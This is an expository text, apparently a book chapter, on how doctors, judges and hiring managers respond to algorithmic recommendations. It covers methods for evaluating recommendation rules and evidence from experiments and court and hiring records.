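A trial that randomly shows or hides recommendations tests only the recommendations that one system already makes. If a hospital's software recommends treatment for every older patient, the trial can show how doctors respond to that advice, but not how they would respond to advice to wait. If the software instead randomly recommends treatment or waiting for similar patients, the hospital can learn which advice changes doctors' decisions and whether the changes help. It can also use the records to estimate how well a different set of recommendations would work.

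### Estimating the value of a new rule

Suppose a hospital's software recommends treatment for every patient. For a random 20% of younger patients and 50% of older ones, the hospital replaces that recommendation with advice to wait. Doctors can override either recommendation.

| Patients | Recommendation | Number | Good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | Treat | 400 | 280 (70%) |
| Younger | Wait | 100 | 76 (76%) |
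| Older | Treat | 250 | 150 (60%) |
| Older | Wait | 250 | 125 (50%) |

The hospital is considering a new rule that recommends waiting for younger patients and treatment for older ones. By chance, 350 patients already received the advice this rule would give, and 226 of them (64.6%) did well. But only 100 of the 350 are younger, compared with half of all patients. To correct for this, the hospital divides one by each patient's chance of receiving the advice they got, which gives a weight of 5 for the younger patients and 2 for the older ones. The estimated success rate under the new rule is then

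(5 × 76 + 2 × 150) ÷ (5 × 100 + 2 × 250) = 68%

The same calculation gives 65% for the current rule. The new rule is therefore 3 points better, although the unweighted average made it look slightly worse.

In general,

estimated value = Σ wY ÷ Σ w, with w = 1{R = f(X)} ÷ p

where X stands for the recorded characteristics of a case, f(X) is what the new rule would recommend, and p is the probability with which the software gave the recommendation that it did give. Cases in which the two recommendations differ get a weight of zero.

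The outcomes reflect whatever doctors did after seeing the advice, so the estimate measures the rule's value when doctors are free to override it. Doctors' private information doesn't bias the estimate, and it requires neither exclusion nor monotone response. Unlike the earlier formula for a rule's value, it doesn't require identifying which decisions the advice changed.

This method requires a lot of data. In the example, the 3-point gain has a margin of error of nearly 5 points, mainly because the software advised only 100 younger patients to wait. If it had never given them that advice, the hospital could not use the records to estimate how the new rule would work for them. A hospital can test many rules on the same records, but the best score will probably be partly due to luck, so the hospital should check that rule on new cases.

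The problem is worse when a patient receives advice repeatedly. If software chose at random between two recommendations every four hours, only one patient in 1,024 would receive recommendations that matched a given rule's ten times in a row.

The formula is a simple case of weighted importance sampling, which researchers also use on records without randomization. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, applied it to 6,928 intensive care patients. They had to estimate the probability that doctors would choose each treatment, so doctors' private information could bias the result. The AI's recommendations scored better than the doctors' decisions overall, but their performance relative to the doctors' fell significantly in some kinds of complex cases. The AI's scores estimate what would happen if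 doctors always followed it, not how they would actually use its advice.

### An experiment with five hiring rules

Researchers can also randomly assign each person a whole algorithm instead of randomizing individual recommendations. McLaughlin and Spiess did this in the hiring experiment mentioned earlier, in which 1,083 online participants each made 25 decisions about hypothetical applicants. Participants knew which role an applicant wanted, and the algorithm had access to the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, compared with 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants. Either the role or the personality type alone was enough to get 76% of decisions right.

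Participants could see which personality types their algorithm recommended hiring or rejecting. These are the results in the paper's November 2026 version:

| Algorithm | Recommends hiring | Recommends rejecting | Participants' correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 69.5% |
| Predictive | B, C, D, E | A | 76.2% |
| Triage | D, E | A | 78.8% |
| Complementary triage | D | A, E | 80.1% |
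| Complementary | B, C, D | A, E | 81.6% |

The predictive algorithm is the most accurate one possible without knowing the role. The complementary algorithm disregards engineering applicants, because participants already know to hire them, and gives the best advice for everyone else. If participants had always followed it, they would have been right about 18 of the 25 applicants, compared with 19 for the predictive algorithm. But participants who received its advice did better than both unassisted participants and the best algorithm alone.

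For example, three of the five type E applicants were good: both engineers and one of the other three. Advice to hire all five is right for three applicants, and advice to reject all five is right for only two. But a participant who is advised to reject all five, and overrides that advice for the engineers, gets four right. The complementary algorithm made more errors than the predictive one, but it made them where people could easily correct them.

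A perfectly rational participant would have done best with the complementary triage algorithm, getting 24 of the 25 decisions right, but actual participants did no better with it than with the simpler complementary algorithm. Of the 961 participants who had an algorithm, 376 wrongly answered at least one question about how it worked, and they did no better with the other designs than with the predictive one. An employer might struggle to repeat the success because, unlike McLaughlin and Spiess, it may not know exactly what its decision-makers know about each applicant.

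### When people respond to the whole rule

The weighted estimate assumes that people respond to a recommendation the same way whichever rule produced it. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that this can fail, since advice to hire someone means little if the algorithm recommends hiring everyone.

Their results suggest that it did fail. For each personality type, they took the recommendation whose recipients made the most correct decisions. If responses didn't depend on the rule, combining these recommendations should produce an algorithm at least as good as any of the five, apart from chance. The combination was the triage algorithm, but its participants scored 2.8 points lower than those with the complementary algorithm. Given the published standard errors, chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

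One likely reason is that the absence of a recommendation meant different things in different groups. Participants with the triage algorithm could infer from it that the applicant was type B or C, while participants with no algorithm could infer nothing.

Doctors who know that some of the advice is random may give all of it less weight, so the records would understate how much they would rely on a dependable system. The weighted estimate is therefore a good way to find promising rules, but a hospital should still test the chosen rule in a separate trial.

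### Giving advice less often

Responses can also depend on how often people receive advice. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, asked 1,096 online participants to predict how likely each of 50 real defendants was to violate the terms of their pretrial release. Participants first entered their own prediction. Depending on their group, they might then see an algorithm's estimate and could revise their answer.

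| When participants saw the estimate | Accuracy score | Adopted the estimate exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| At random, about a third of the time | 0.755 | 68% |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% |
| When a model predicted that it would help | 0.781 | 74% |
| Whenever it was in fact more accurate | 0.825 | 72% |

The score is one minus the squared error, so 1 is perfect. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. The last column leaves out cases in which the participant's first answer already equalled the estimate. The last row shows how much the score could improve with better timing, but no real system could achieve that improvement because it would have to know what each defendant went on to do.

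The random-timing group makes it possible to separate the effect of giving less advice from the effect of choosing when to give it. Participants in that group did slightly worse than those who always saw the estimate, so giving less advice did not by itself improve performance. Participants did better than both groups when the model chose the timing, because the advice came at better moments. The model had been trained on 6,250 earlier predictions to identify when the algorithm was likely to be more accurate than the person.

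Whether a court should prefer the model's timing depends on which errors matter more. If a prediction above 30% counts as a high-risk label, participants who always saw the estimate mislabelled 38% of the defendants who kept to their terms. The model's timing reduced this to 23%, but it also raised the share of violators labelled low risk from 42% to 51%.

Noti and Chen also found that, in the random-timing group, where chance determined how much advice each participant received, those who received less were more likely to adopt it (a correlation of −0.23). They call this a scarcity effect. It might explain why participants who always saw the estimate adopted it so rarely, although they caution that the experiment can't rule out other causes. If the effect is real, records from a system that advises on every case would understate how strongly people respond to one that advises rarely.

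Another reason to withhold some recommendations is that people may follow them to avoid blame. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a decision-maker who expects more trouble for a mistake made against the algorithm's recommendation than for the same mistake made without one. A judge might then detain someone she believes is safe to release because the algorithm recommended detention. In this model, an algorithm can improve decisions by giving no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain, because the judge is free to act on what she knows.

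### Adapting a recommendation

People can also use a recommendation without accepting it. Sivaraman and colleagues gave 228 American critical care physicians four to six difficult sepsis cases based on real patients. Each was randomly assigned one of three kinds of AI advice and decided one case without any. Five experts, who did not see the AI's advice, had rated the 14 to 16 possible treatments for each case.

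| Advice | Chose a top-rated treatment | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

To simulate always following the advice, the researchers sampled only those choices by unassisted physicians that agreed with it. Physicians who saw one recommended treatment did far better than this simulation, but so did unassisted physicians, so the gap doesn't show that the advice helped. The relevant comparison is between these two groups of physicians, and the difference (56.3% versus 47.1%) was not statistically significant. Physicians who saw one recommended treatment did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid.

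The physicians chose a combination of fluids and blood-pressure drugs, so they could accept one part of a recommendation and adjust the other. The researchers called a treatment "adjacent" if it was one step away from the recommendation in fluids or in drugs, but not both. When the single recommendation was poor, 38.8% of choices were adjacent to it, compared with 25.5% among unassisted physicians. When it was good, 21.3% were adjacent, compared with 48.7% among unassisted physicians. The increase with poor recommendations was not statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two changes was.

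When the advice was poor, adjacent treatments were also much more likely to be top-rated than treatments further away. The AI may therefore have improved some decisions that a simple count would record as overrides. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that an unexpected recommendation led physicians to reconsider the case. This is plausible but tentative, because the researchers added the analysis after collecting the data. With only six cases, the pattern may also depend on where the best treatments happened to lie.

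### Wrong advice, on purpose and by accident

Researchers can also vary what a recommendation says by giving some people bad advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues report an experiment, run from April 2022 to January 2023, in which 457 American clinicians diagnosed the causes of breathing failure in written cases. Each clinician saw some cases without AI, some with a standard model's predictions and some with predictions from deliberately biased models. One biased model predicted that patients aged 80 or older were likely to have pneumonia, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

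Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while the biased models lowered it by 11.3. Some clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that the model relied on, which could reveal that it was using something irrelevant, such as low bone density. With heatmaps, the biased models lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement over the 11.3-point drop without them.

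A trial of the standard model alone would have found a benefit and missed this risk. If these effects held in practice, the losses from a model that was biased in about one case in five would cancel its gains. The models and explanations are several years old, so the figures may not apply to current systems. The balance could also differ because half the predictions clinicians saw in the experiment came from biased models, and they might respond differently to a model that was usually right.

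What a recommendation says sometimes varies without an experiment, because of a policy change or a mistake. In Kentucky, a policy change added recommendations to the risk scores that judges see. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies a mistake in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare hotline workers use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault left some of the score's inputs at zero, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score.

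The highest-risk cases carried a label calling for investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They investigated 66% of the cases with this label, but only 57% of the cases that received it in error. When the correct score called for the label, they investigated about the same share of cases regardless of the score they saw. This suggests that they noticed many serious cases even when the displayed score understated the risk.

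Because the errors were not random, it is not a clean estimate of the harm from wrong scores. Setting an input to zero matters only if the family has the history that the input should record, and workers could still see that history in the county's database. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Newer workers, or workers who could see only the score, might have caught fewer errors. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment could also see each patient's history, test results and X-rays, but the biased predictions still misled them.

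### When random advice is acceptable

De-Arteaga and colleagues note that a randomized trial of wrong scores would not have been ethical. Letting people override the advice is not a sufficient safeguard, since the clinicians who saw biased predictions could also reject them.

Random advice is easier to justify when the options seem about equally good. Suppose software predicts that 71% of patients like this one will recover with one drug and 70% with another. If the predictions are right, recommending each drug half the time lowers the expected recovery rate by at most half a percentage point compared with always recommending the better one. If they are wrong, the trial may reveal it. Such cases may be common even in serious illness. In the sepsis experiment, the experts rated at least three treatments as somewhat likely to help each patient.

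A hospital can also randomize between options it has already approved. If its doctors consider either 40% or 50% a reasonable risk threshold for an alert, the software can always alert them above 50%, never alert them below 40%, and decide at random in between. The results apply only to patients between the two thresholds, so they can't show whether an alert at 20% would help.

Doctors should know that the software chooses at random among acceptable options. Otherwise a doctor might set aside a good reason for preferring one drug because she assumes the software had a better reason for recommending the other. Telling her may make her less responsive to the advice than she would be to a finished system, but it would be better to test the finished system in a later trial than to mislead her in this one.

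Where bad advice could do serious harm, researchers can use hypothetical or past cases. Noti and Chen chose defendants whom courts had already released, so they knew who had violated the terms of their release, but their results may not apply to the kinds of defendants whom courts detain. The sepsis experiment had to rely on expert ratings because nobody could observe how a patient would have fared under each treatment. Participants in such experiments may take less care than they would at work, since their answers don't affect any patient or defendant.

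## Evidence from risk scores in sentencing and bail

Court records show how judges treat advice when someone's freedom depends on it. Dane County randomized what judges saw, but few courts do. Researchers instead compare nearly identical defendants who get different recommendations because they fall on either side of a score's cutoff, or compare decisions before and after courts began using a score. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, concludes that such tools have had a modest effect or none on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The average sentence for nonviolent crimes in Virginia fits that conclusion, but some sentences there became longer and others shorter. In Kentucky, however, the effect was large.

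### Virginia's two scores

When Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent crimes, it also set a goal of keeping 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. A new sentencing commission built a risk score to identify which ones. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studies what judges did with it. An earlier version of the paper (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) also covers a separate score for sex offences.

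| | Nonviolent score | Sex-offence score |
|---|---|---|
| Statewide use began | July 2002 | July 2001 |
| Predicts | New felony conviction within three years | Arrest for a sex offence or other crime against a person within five years |
| Recommendation | Below a cutoff: diversion, meaning no jail or prison, or a shorter jail term instead of prison | Above three cutoffs: the top of the recommended sentencing range rises by 50%, 100% or 300% |

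Both scores add up points for factors such as age, employment and criminal record. On the nonviolent score, being under 30 adds 13 points, while five or more past jail or prison terms add 9.

Judges see the recommendation as a ticked box on the cover sheet of the sentencing guidelines, and they are free to disregard it. They can look up the points on the pages behind, but neither score comes with a probability of reoffending. (Most cases end in guilty pleas, often after a deal, so the sentences also reflect choices by prosecutors.)

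### At the cutoff

Stevenson and Doleac used regression discontinuity to compare defendants whose scores fell just on either side of a cutoff. These defendants were alike in age, race, recent convictions and guideline-recommended sentence, so a sudden difference in their actual sentences is probably due to the tool's recommendation. Nonviolent defendants who narrowly missed a recommendation for diversion were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. Sex offenders just above the lowest cutoff were also 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 34% longer.

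Judges diverted 44% of nonviolent defendants recommended for diversion and 16% of those who were not. Much of that gap would probably exist without the recommendations, because they go to defendants with low risk scores, who tend to have shorter criminal records.

### Before and after adoption

To estimate the effect of adopting the nonviolent score, Stevenson and Doleac compared the change in eligible defendants' sentences after July 2002 with the change for ineligible defendants, such as people convicted of assault. This method, called difference-in-differences, works if the two groups' sentences would otherwise have moved in parallel, as they had before 2002. It comes close to measuring the effect of showing the score, with unassisted decisions as the baseline, although courts skipped the assessment in some eligible cases. The published paper's appendix, Stevenson and Doleac (2023), gives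 these estimates:

| Outcome | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Going to jail or prison | +1.0 points | −0.7 to 2.7 |
| Sentence length | +4% | −0.4% to 9% |
| New felony conviction within three years of sentencing | +0.8 points | −0.3 to 1.9 |

The score therefore didn't achieve its purpose of reducing incarceration. The data also rule out a fall of more than about 0.3 points in new convictions. When the three years are counted from release instead of sentencing, new convictions rose by 1.6 points, which is unlikely to be chance, though new charges over the same period showed no clear change.

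The average sentence barely changed because judges became harsher with some defendants and more lenient with others. In the 2019 version, sentences rose by about 10% for the fifth of defendants with the highest predicted scores and fell by about 7% for the fifth with the lowest. A judge who sees an unticked box can infer that the defendant scored above the cutoff, so the score can also affect defendants on that side. Suppose 80% of defendants near the cutoff would go to jail or prison without the score. If the score lowers that to 77% just below the cutoff and raises it to 83% just above, the two groups differ by 6 points but the overall average is still 80%.

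The sex-offence score had the opposite of its intended effect. It could recommend only longer sentences, yet after its introduction the share of people convicted of rape who went to jail or prison fell by 5 points, and their sentences became about 24% shorter. (Stevenson and Doleac left sexual assault out of this comparison because the score also changed how Virginia calculated the recommended sentence for that crime.)

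Moving prison places from low scorers to high scorers should have reduced crime if the score identified risks that judges would have missed. Incarceration did seem to prevent some crime, since nonviolent defendants just above the cutoff were 8 points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years. (That is more than a 6-point rise in incarceration could explain alone, so longer sentences or chance probably contributed.)

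But the score was a weak predictor. If we pick at random one defendant who reoffended and one who didn't, the one who reoffended has the higher score about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A machine-learning model with more data reached only 59%. Judges may already have known most of what the score could add. The jump in sentences at the cutoff also shrank after the first two years, which suggests judges did not find the score very useful.

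### Young defendants and strict adherence

Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, but judges treated it as a reason for leniency. Defendants under 23 received sentences about 23% shorter than older defendants with the same score, recommended sentence and judge. They were also 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to get diversion than older defendants with the same score, whether or not the box was ticked.

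Adopting the score still hurt young defendants. Relative to older defendants, their chance of going to jail or prison rose by 4 percentage points and their sentences lengthened by about 12%.

Stevenson and Doleac then simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. This isn't straightforward, because a recommendation for diversion doesn't specify an exact sentence, and defendants above the cutoff have no recommendation to follow. The appendix tries four versions:

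| Sentence below the cutoff | Sentence above the cutoff | Change in share going to jail or prison | Change for under-23s relative to older defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Actual sentence | −19 points | +12 points |
| None, or 12 months in jail instead of prison | Actual sentence | −7 points | +8 points |
| None, or 12 months in jail instead of prison | Average for the same score and guidelines | +5 points | +11 points |
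| None | Average for the same score and guidelines | −7 points | +16 points |
| *What actually happened* | | +1 point | +4 points |

The published paper concludes that strict adherence would have meant less incarceration but longer sentences for young people. The result for young people holds in all four versions, while incarceration falls in three. It rises in the other, probably because the simulation gives everyone in a group the group's average sentence. If even one person in a group went to jail, that average is above zero, so everyone in the group goes to jail in the simulation.

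None of this shows that the advice was good. The simulations change sentences but don't estimate the effect on crime, because Stevenson and Doleac considered it too speculative to guess what people in prison would have done if free. Much of the simulated fall in incarceration follows directly from the assumption that judges divert everyone below the cutoff. The commission set that cutoff to meet the 25% target, not because diversion was known to work best below it. The simulations also assume that prosecutors wouldn't respond, for example by offering different plea deals. Near the cutoff, where there is evidence on outcomes, diversion spared people time in jail or prison but seems to have led to more new charges.

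### Kentucky's recommendations

A risk score gives a prediction, such as a 30% chance that someone will miss court. A recommendation also depends on how bad each mistake would be, so the same 30% could lead to advice to release or to detain. Judges in Virginia and Dane County received the score and the recommendation together, which makes their effects hard to separate. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied a rare case in which the recommendation came later than the score.

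In Kentucky, a court officer telephones a judge within a day of an arrest to discuss bail. By early 2011, the officer could report a risk level based on a score from 0 to 24, with 0 to 5 points counting as low, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. In June 2011, a new law recommended "lenient bail", meaning release without a payment, for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people at high risk and did not change how the score was calculated.

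The recommendation for lenient bail applied to 90% of cases, but judges had been giving lenient bail in only 32%, so following it every time would have been a big change. Albright examined about 131,000 bail decisions and found that lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, in low- and moderate-risk cases and hardly changed in high-risk cases. Kentucky judges therefore don't seem to have treated the lack of a recommendation as a reason for severity, whereas judges in Virginia apparently did.

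The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored, so part of the increase could be due to the prediction. To separate the two, Albright measured how much more often judges gave lenient bail just below each boundary between risk levels than just above it:

| Boundary | What differs across it after June 2011 | Gap before | Gap after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
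| Low to moderate | Risk level only | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Moderate to high | Risk level and recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |

At the boundary between low and moderate risk, the gap before the law was 80% as large as the gap after it, which suggests that judges were already using risk levels in about 80% of cases. Albright calculates that wider use of the levels can explain at most 1.6 percentage points of the increase at the moderate-to-high boundary, leaving 4.6 to 6.2 points due to the recommendation. Judges gave lenient bail in 16% of cases just above that boundary, so the recommendation made lenient bail 30% to 40% more common in these marginal cases, although the underlying prediction had not changed.

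That range does not include sampling error, and Albright had less than three months of data from before the law. But a second check supports the result. Lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, in misdemeanour cases with no risk factors, where judges hardly needed a score to see that the risk was low.

### Blame for mistakes

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging to the judge. If someone released without a payment commits a crime, the judge can point out that the legislature recommended the release.

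A judge might rate the expected downside of requiring money bail, which may keep the defendant in jail, at 3, and the blame for releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime at 10. Lenient bail is then better for the judge whenever the risk is below 30% (3 ÷ 10). If the recommendation reduces the blame from 10 to 6, the threshold rises to 50% (3 ÷ 6). A defendant with a 40% risk now gets lenient bail, although the judge's estimate of the risk has not changed.

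Judges' wish to avoid blame may also explain the shorter sentences for rape in Virginia. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score gives them a second opinion to cite if someone they treated leniently reoffends.

The Kentucky results are good evidence that recommendations do more than give judges information, but they don't prove that blame explains the effect. Judges also had to give a reason for overriding the recommendation, though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough, and some judges may have deferred to the legislature.

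The algorithm's information can't explain most of the additional leniency, because judges usually had that information already. The score determined which defendants received the recommendation, but the state chose to recommend lenient bail for scores below 14. According to Albright, a cutoff of 4 would have matched how often judges were already giving lenient bail.

A trial that compared judges who had no tool with judges who had both the algorithm's prediction and its recommendation would measure only the combined effect of the two. Separating them would take a third group of judges who saw only the prediction. Albright's study measures only bail decisions. To find out whether the changed decisions were good ones, even a three-group trial would also need to track missed court dates and new arrests.

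### Elections and indifference

Pressure on judges can also increase adherence. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards.

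Rates of pretrial misconduct changed little. Either the additional detentions were too few to affect the overall rate, or many of the people detained would not have missed court or committed a crime. Evaluators who treated adherence as a sign of good advice would conclude that the algorithm improved before each election and got worse after it.

Dasha Pruss interviewed judges in Pennsylvania for *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) and found that they almost entirely disregarded a risk score for sentencing. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute stresses the role of the organisations where judges work, which suggests that personal distrust of algorithms does not fully explain this.

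If nobody uses a score, the effect of showing it is zero, however accurate it is, and any adherence is just baseline agreement.

### Error, bias or other aims

When judges override a score, they may be misjudging the risk, treating some groups unfairly or pursuing aims that the score leaves out.

The case that overrides are errors is strongest in bail, where the law has the narrow aims of getting people to court and protecting the public. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues conclude in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (2024) that judges who rarely follow the recommendations could release more people without affecting public safety if they followed them more often. This assumes that they would get the same results as judges who already follow the recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*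 that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

Sentencing has broader aims, including rehabilitation and punishment in proportion to blame. American law has long treated young people as less to blame for their crimes, and some states extend special leniency to offenders in their early twenties. Stevenson and Doleac therefore doubt that Virginia's judges were simply bad at predicting what young defendants would do.

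This reading is more plausible, but researchers can't confirm it from the sentencing data, because a judge who wrongly thought that young offenders rarely reoffend would impose the same sentences. Researchers could show judges the reoffending rates by age and see whether they are still lenient toward young offenders.

Suppose a judge diverts a 20-year-old with a 30% risk of reoffending and imprisons a 45-year-old with a 20% risk. Researchers who compare judges with algorithms on reoffending alone would count this as a prediction error, even if the judge knew both risks and considered the 20-year-old less to blame.

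Judges' reasons may also concern the score itself. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) points out that scores can misrepresent risk in ways that undermine the legitimacy of the officials who use them.

The racial pattern in Virginia is harder to defend. Among defendants with the same score, recommended sentence and judge, Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer. The gap remained when Stevenson and Doleac also adjusted for a second risk score that included race. Details missing from the records could explain some of the gap, but unequal treatment is a serious possibility. In Kentucky, Albright found in an earlier draft (2023) that the recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because some judges followed them more than others.

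Requiring judges to follow the recommendations might not fix this. White defendants in Virginia were more likely to score below the cutoff, so automatic diversion would have benefited them more often. Across the four simulations, strict adherence changed Black defendants' chance of jail or prison, relative to white defendants, by between −2 and +3 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

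## Hiring managers who overrule test recommendations

Sentencing has several aims, so a judge who departs from a risk score may not be making a mistake. An employer filling routine jobs has narrower aims, and its records show how long each hire stays. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) uses such records to study managers who overrule a job test. The more often managers overruled the test, the sooner their hires left, which suggests that they weren't acting only on better information.

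The data come from a company that sells the test and from 15 of its clients, all hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job. The researchers could not name the job but compare it to data entry, grading standardized tests and call-centre work. Workers who left had stayed a median of 99 days. The first several weeks were usually paid training, so turnover was expensive.

Applicants spent 30 to 60 minutes answering online questions about their skills, their personality and how they would handle situations at work. An algorithm built from the records of earlier workers then rated 48% of them green (the best rating), 32% yellow and 20% red. Recruiters, whom the researchers call managers, saw this rating as well as the applicant's résumé and interview. Their firms encouraged them to use the rating but let them hire whom they preferred. The data from after the firms adopted the test cover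 about 403,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers.

### The effect of adopting the test

A simple comparison of how long workers stayed is biased against the test, because those hired after it was adopted had less time to build up long stays before the data ended. Among workers who had left, those hired before their location adopted the test had stayed 252 days on average, and those hired afterwards only 116.

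Hoffman and colleagues avoided this problem because locations adopted the test at different times. In another use of difference-in-differences, they compared people hired in the same month at locations with and without the test, after allowing for each location's usual tenure. They also adjusted for position type, local unemployment, year-to-year changes within each firm and each location's own trend.

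NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* (2016), a summary of the paper's first version, reports that testing raised average tenure by about 15%. The 2017 revision gets a similar figure, 14%, when it counts only jobs that had ended. But its main estimate, which also allows for the 21% of workers still employed, is just over 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 43%. The share of workers who stayed at least a year rose by 7.5 percentage points.

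The firms didn't choose the timing at random, but tenure at the locations that adopted early had not been unusually long or short, or followed an unusual trend. The company that sold the test knew of no other policy change made at the same time. The estimate is therefore fairly good evidence that adopting the test helped these firms, though firms that chose not to buy it might have gained less. Some of the 15 firms had already used another test, so the comparison isn't always with unassisted decisions.

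### Counting exceptions

Hoffman and colleagues call it an exception when a manager hires a yellow applicant while a green one goes unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one does. They count every such pair, so hiring one yellow applicant over three green ones makes three exceptions. The exception rate for a pool of applicants is

(yellow hired × green unhired + red hired × (green unhired + yellow unhired)) ÷ most exceptions possible

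Suppose a manager must hire four people from a pool of five green, three yellow and two red applicants. Hiring both reds and two yellows would produce 22 exceptions, the most possible.

| Manager hires | Exceptions | Exception rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 green | 0 | 0% |
| 3 green, 1 yellow | 1 × 2 = 2 | 9% |
| 3 green, 1 red | 1 × (2 + 3) = 5 | 23% |
| 2 green, 1 yellow, 1 red | 1 × 3 + 1 × (3 + 2) = 8 | 36% |
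| 2 yellow, 2 red | 2 × 5 + 2 × (5 + 1) = 22 | 100% |

Dividing by the maximum makes pools easier to compare, since a manager with few green applicants has fewer chances to pass one over.

A manager can have a low exception rate without being influenced by the test. Someone who hired at random from this pool would have a rate of 38% on average, and a good interviewer who never looked at the colours might have a much lower one. Applicants had no scores before their location adopted the test, so nobody can calculate how often managers agreed with it before they saw its recommendations.

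The real pools were much larger, averaging 260 applicants. Each contained the people one manager was considering for one location in one month. The average exception rate was 22%, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points across managers.

### What exceptions reveal about managers

Managers might make exceptions because an interview told them something that the test missed. To see what this would imply, Hoffman and colleagues model a manager who hires the applicants with the highest expected value of

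(1 − k)a + kb

where a is the applicant's value to the firm and b is anything else that appeals to the manager, such as a shared hobby. The number k, between 0 and 1, measures the manager's bias. It also covers honest mistakes, such as a manager's belief that a firm handshake predicts good work.

If k is zero, the manager passes over a green applicant only when the interviews give good reason to expect more from a yellow one. Managers who learn more from interviews find such reasons more often, so they make more exceptions and better hires. Bias also leads to more exceptions, but to worse hires. If one manager makes more exceptions than another and gets worse hires from a similar pool, better information can't be the whole explanation. The first manager must be biased or mistaken to some degree.

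Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same location and found that those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people whose stays were 6% to 7% shorter. The estimate is not very precise; with every adjustment included, the 95% confidence interval runs from almost no difference to about 10% shorter stays. Put another way, a firm whose managers were all at the 10th percentile for exceptions would have about 15% longer tenure than one whose managers were all at the 90th.

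Locations where managers made more exceptions gained less from adopting the test. The estimates imply that tenure rose by about 10% at a location with an exception rate one standard deviation above average, and by about 46% at a location one standard deviation below.

Neither comparison is at the level of individual exceptions. Hired greens stayed 12 days longer than hired yellows, but that doesn't show that choosing the yellows was a mistake. Managers presumably hired the most promising greens, and the ones they passed over may have been worse than the yellows they chose instead.

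Hoffman and colleagues could observe some of the passed-over applicants because managers hired them in a later month. Greens whom a manager had passed over for a yellow applicant stayed about 4% longer than the yellow, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence on reds is stronger. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds whom managers hired first, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. (The first version of the paper gave larger differences of 8%, 24% and 17%.)

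People hired on a second look may not be typical of everyone passed over. A manager eventually chose them, which suggests they were better than the rest. But the best applicants may have found other jobs by then.

### Other explanations

Applicants were not randomly assigned to managers, so some managers may have had weaker green-rated applicants to choose from. Comparing managers at the same location removes many differences in pay and working conditions. Hoffman and colleagues also adjusted for the number of applicants, the share hired and the mix of colours, and they averaged each manager's exceptions over 18 pools to reduce the effect of an occasional bad month. But these steps wouldn't solve the problem if one recruiter always hired for the least popular shift. Green-rated applicants for that shift might be less committed than their scores suggested, and its workers would leave sooner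 whatever the recruiter did.

The data also record hires but not job offers. If a manager offers jobs to four greens, but two decline and the manager hires two yellows instead, the study counts exceptions although the manager tried to follow the test. Unattractive jobs could cause both more refusals and shorter stays. The results were similar in pools with at least as many greens as jobs, which account for 84% of hires. Pools averaged 260 applicants for about 25 jobs, and nearly half of all applicants were green, so a manager who was turned down could usually have tried another green. But a recruiter who is slow to make offers might lose many of the best greens to other employers and then appear to have poor judgment.

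Managers may also have had aims other than long tenure. An employee of the testing company told the researchers that recruiters often have hiring targets, such as 20 new workers by March 1. A yellow applicant who can start on time may be a sensible choice, although the manager's preference would count as bias in the model if the firm cared only about worker quality.

Another possibility is that managers may have accepted shorter stays to get faster workers. The researchers checked this using tasks completed per hour, which was available for about a quarter of hires and averaged about 8.4. Managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who completed 0.11 fewer tasks an hour, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 fewer to 0.08 more. Greater speed therefore doesn't seem to make up for the shorter stays.

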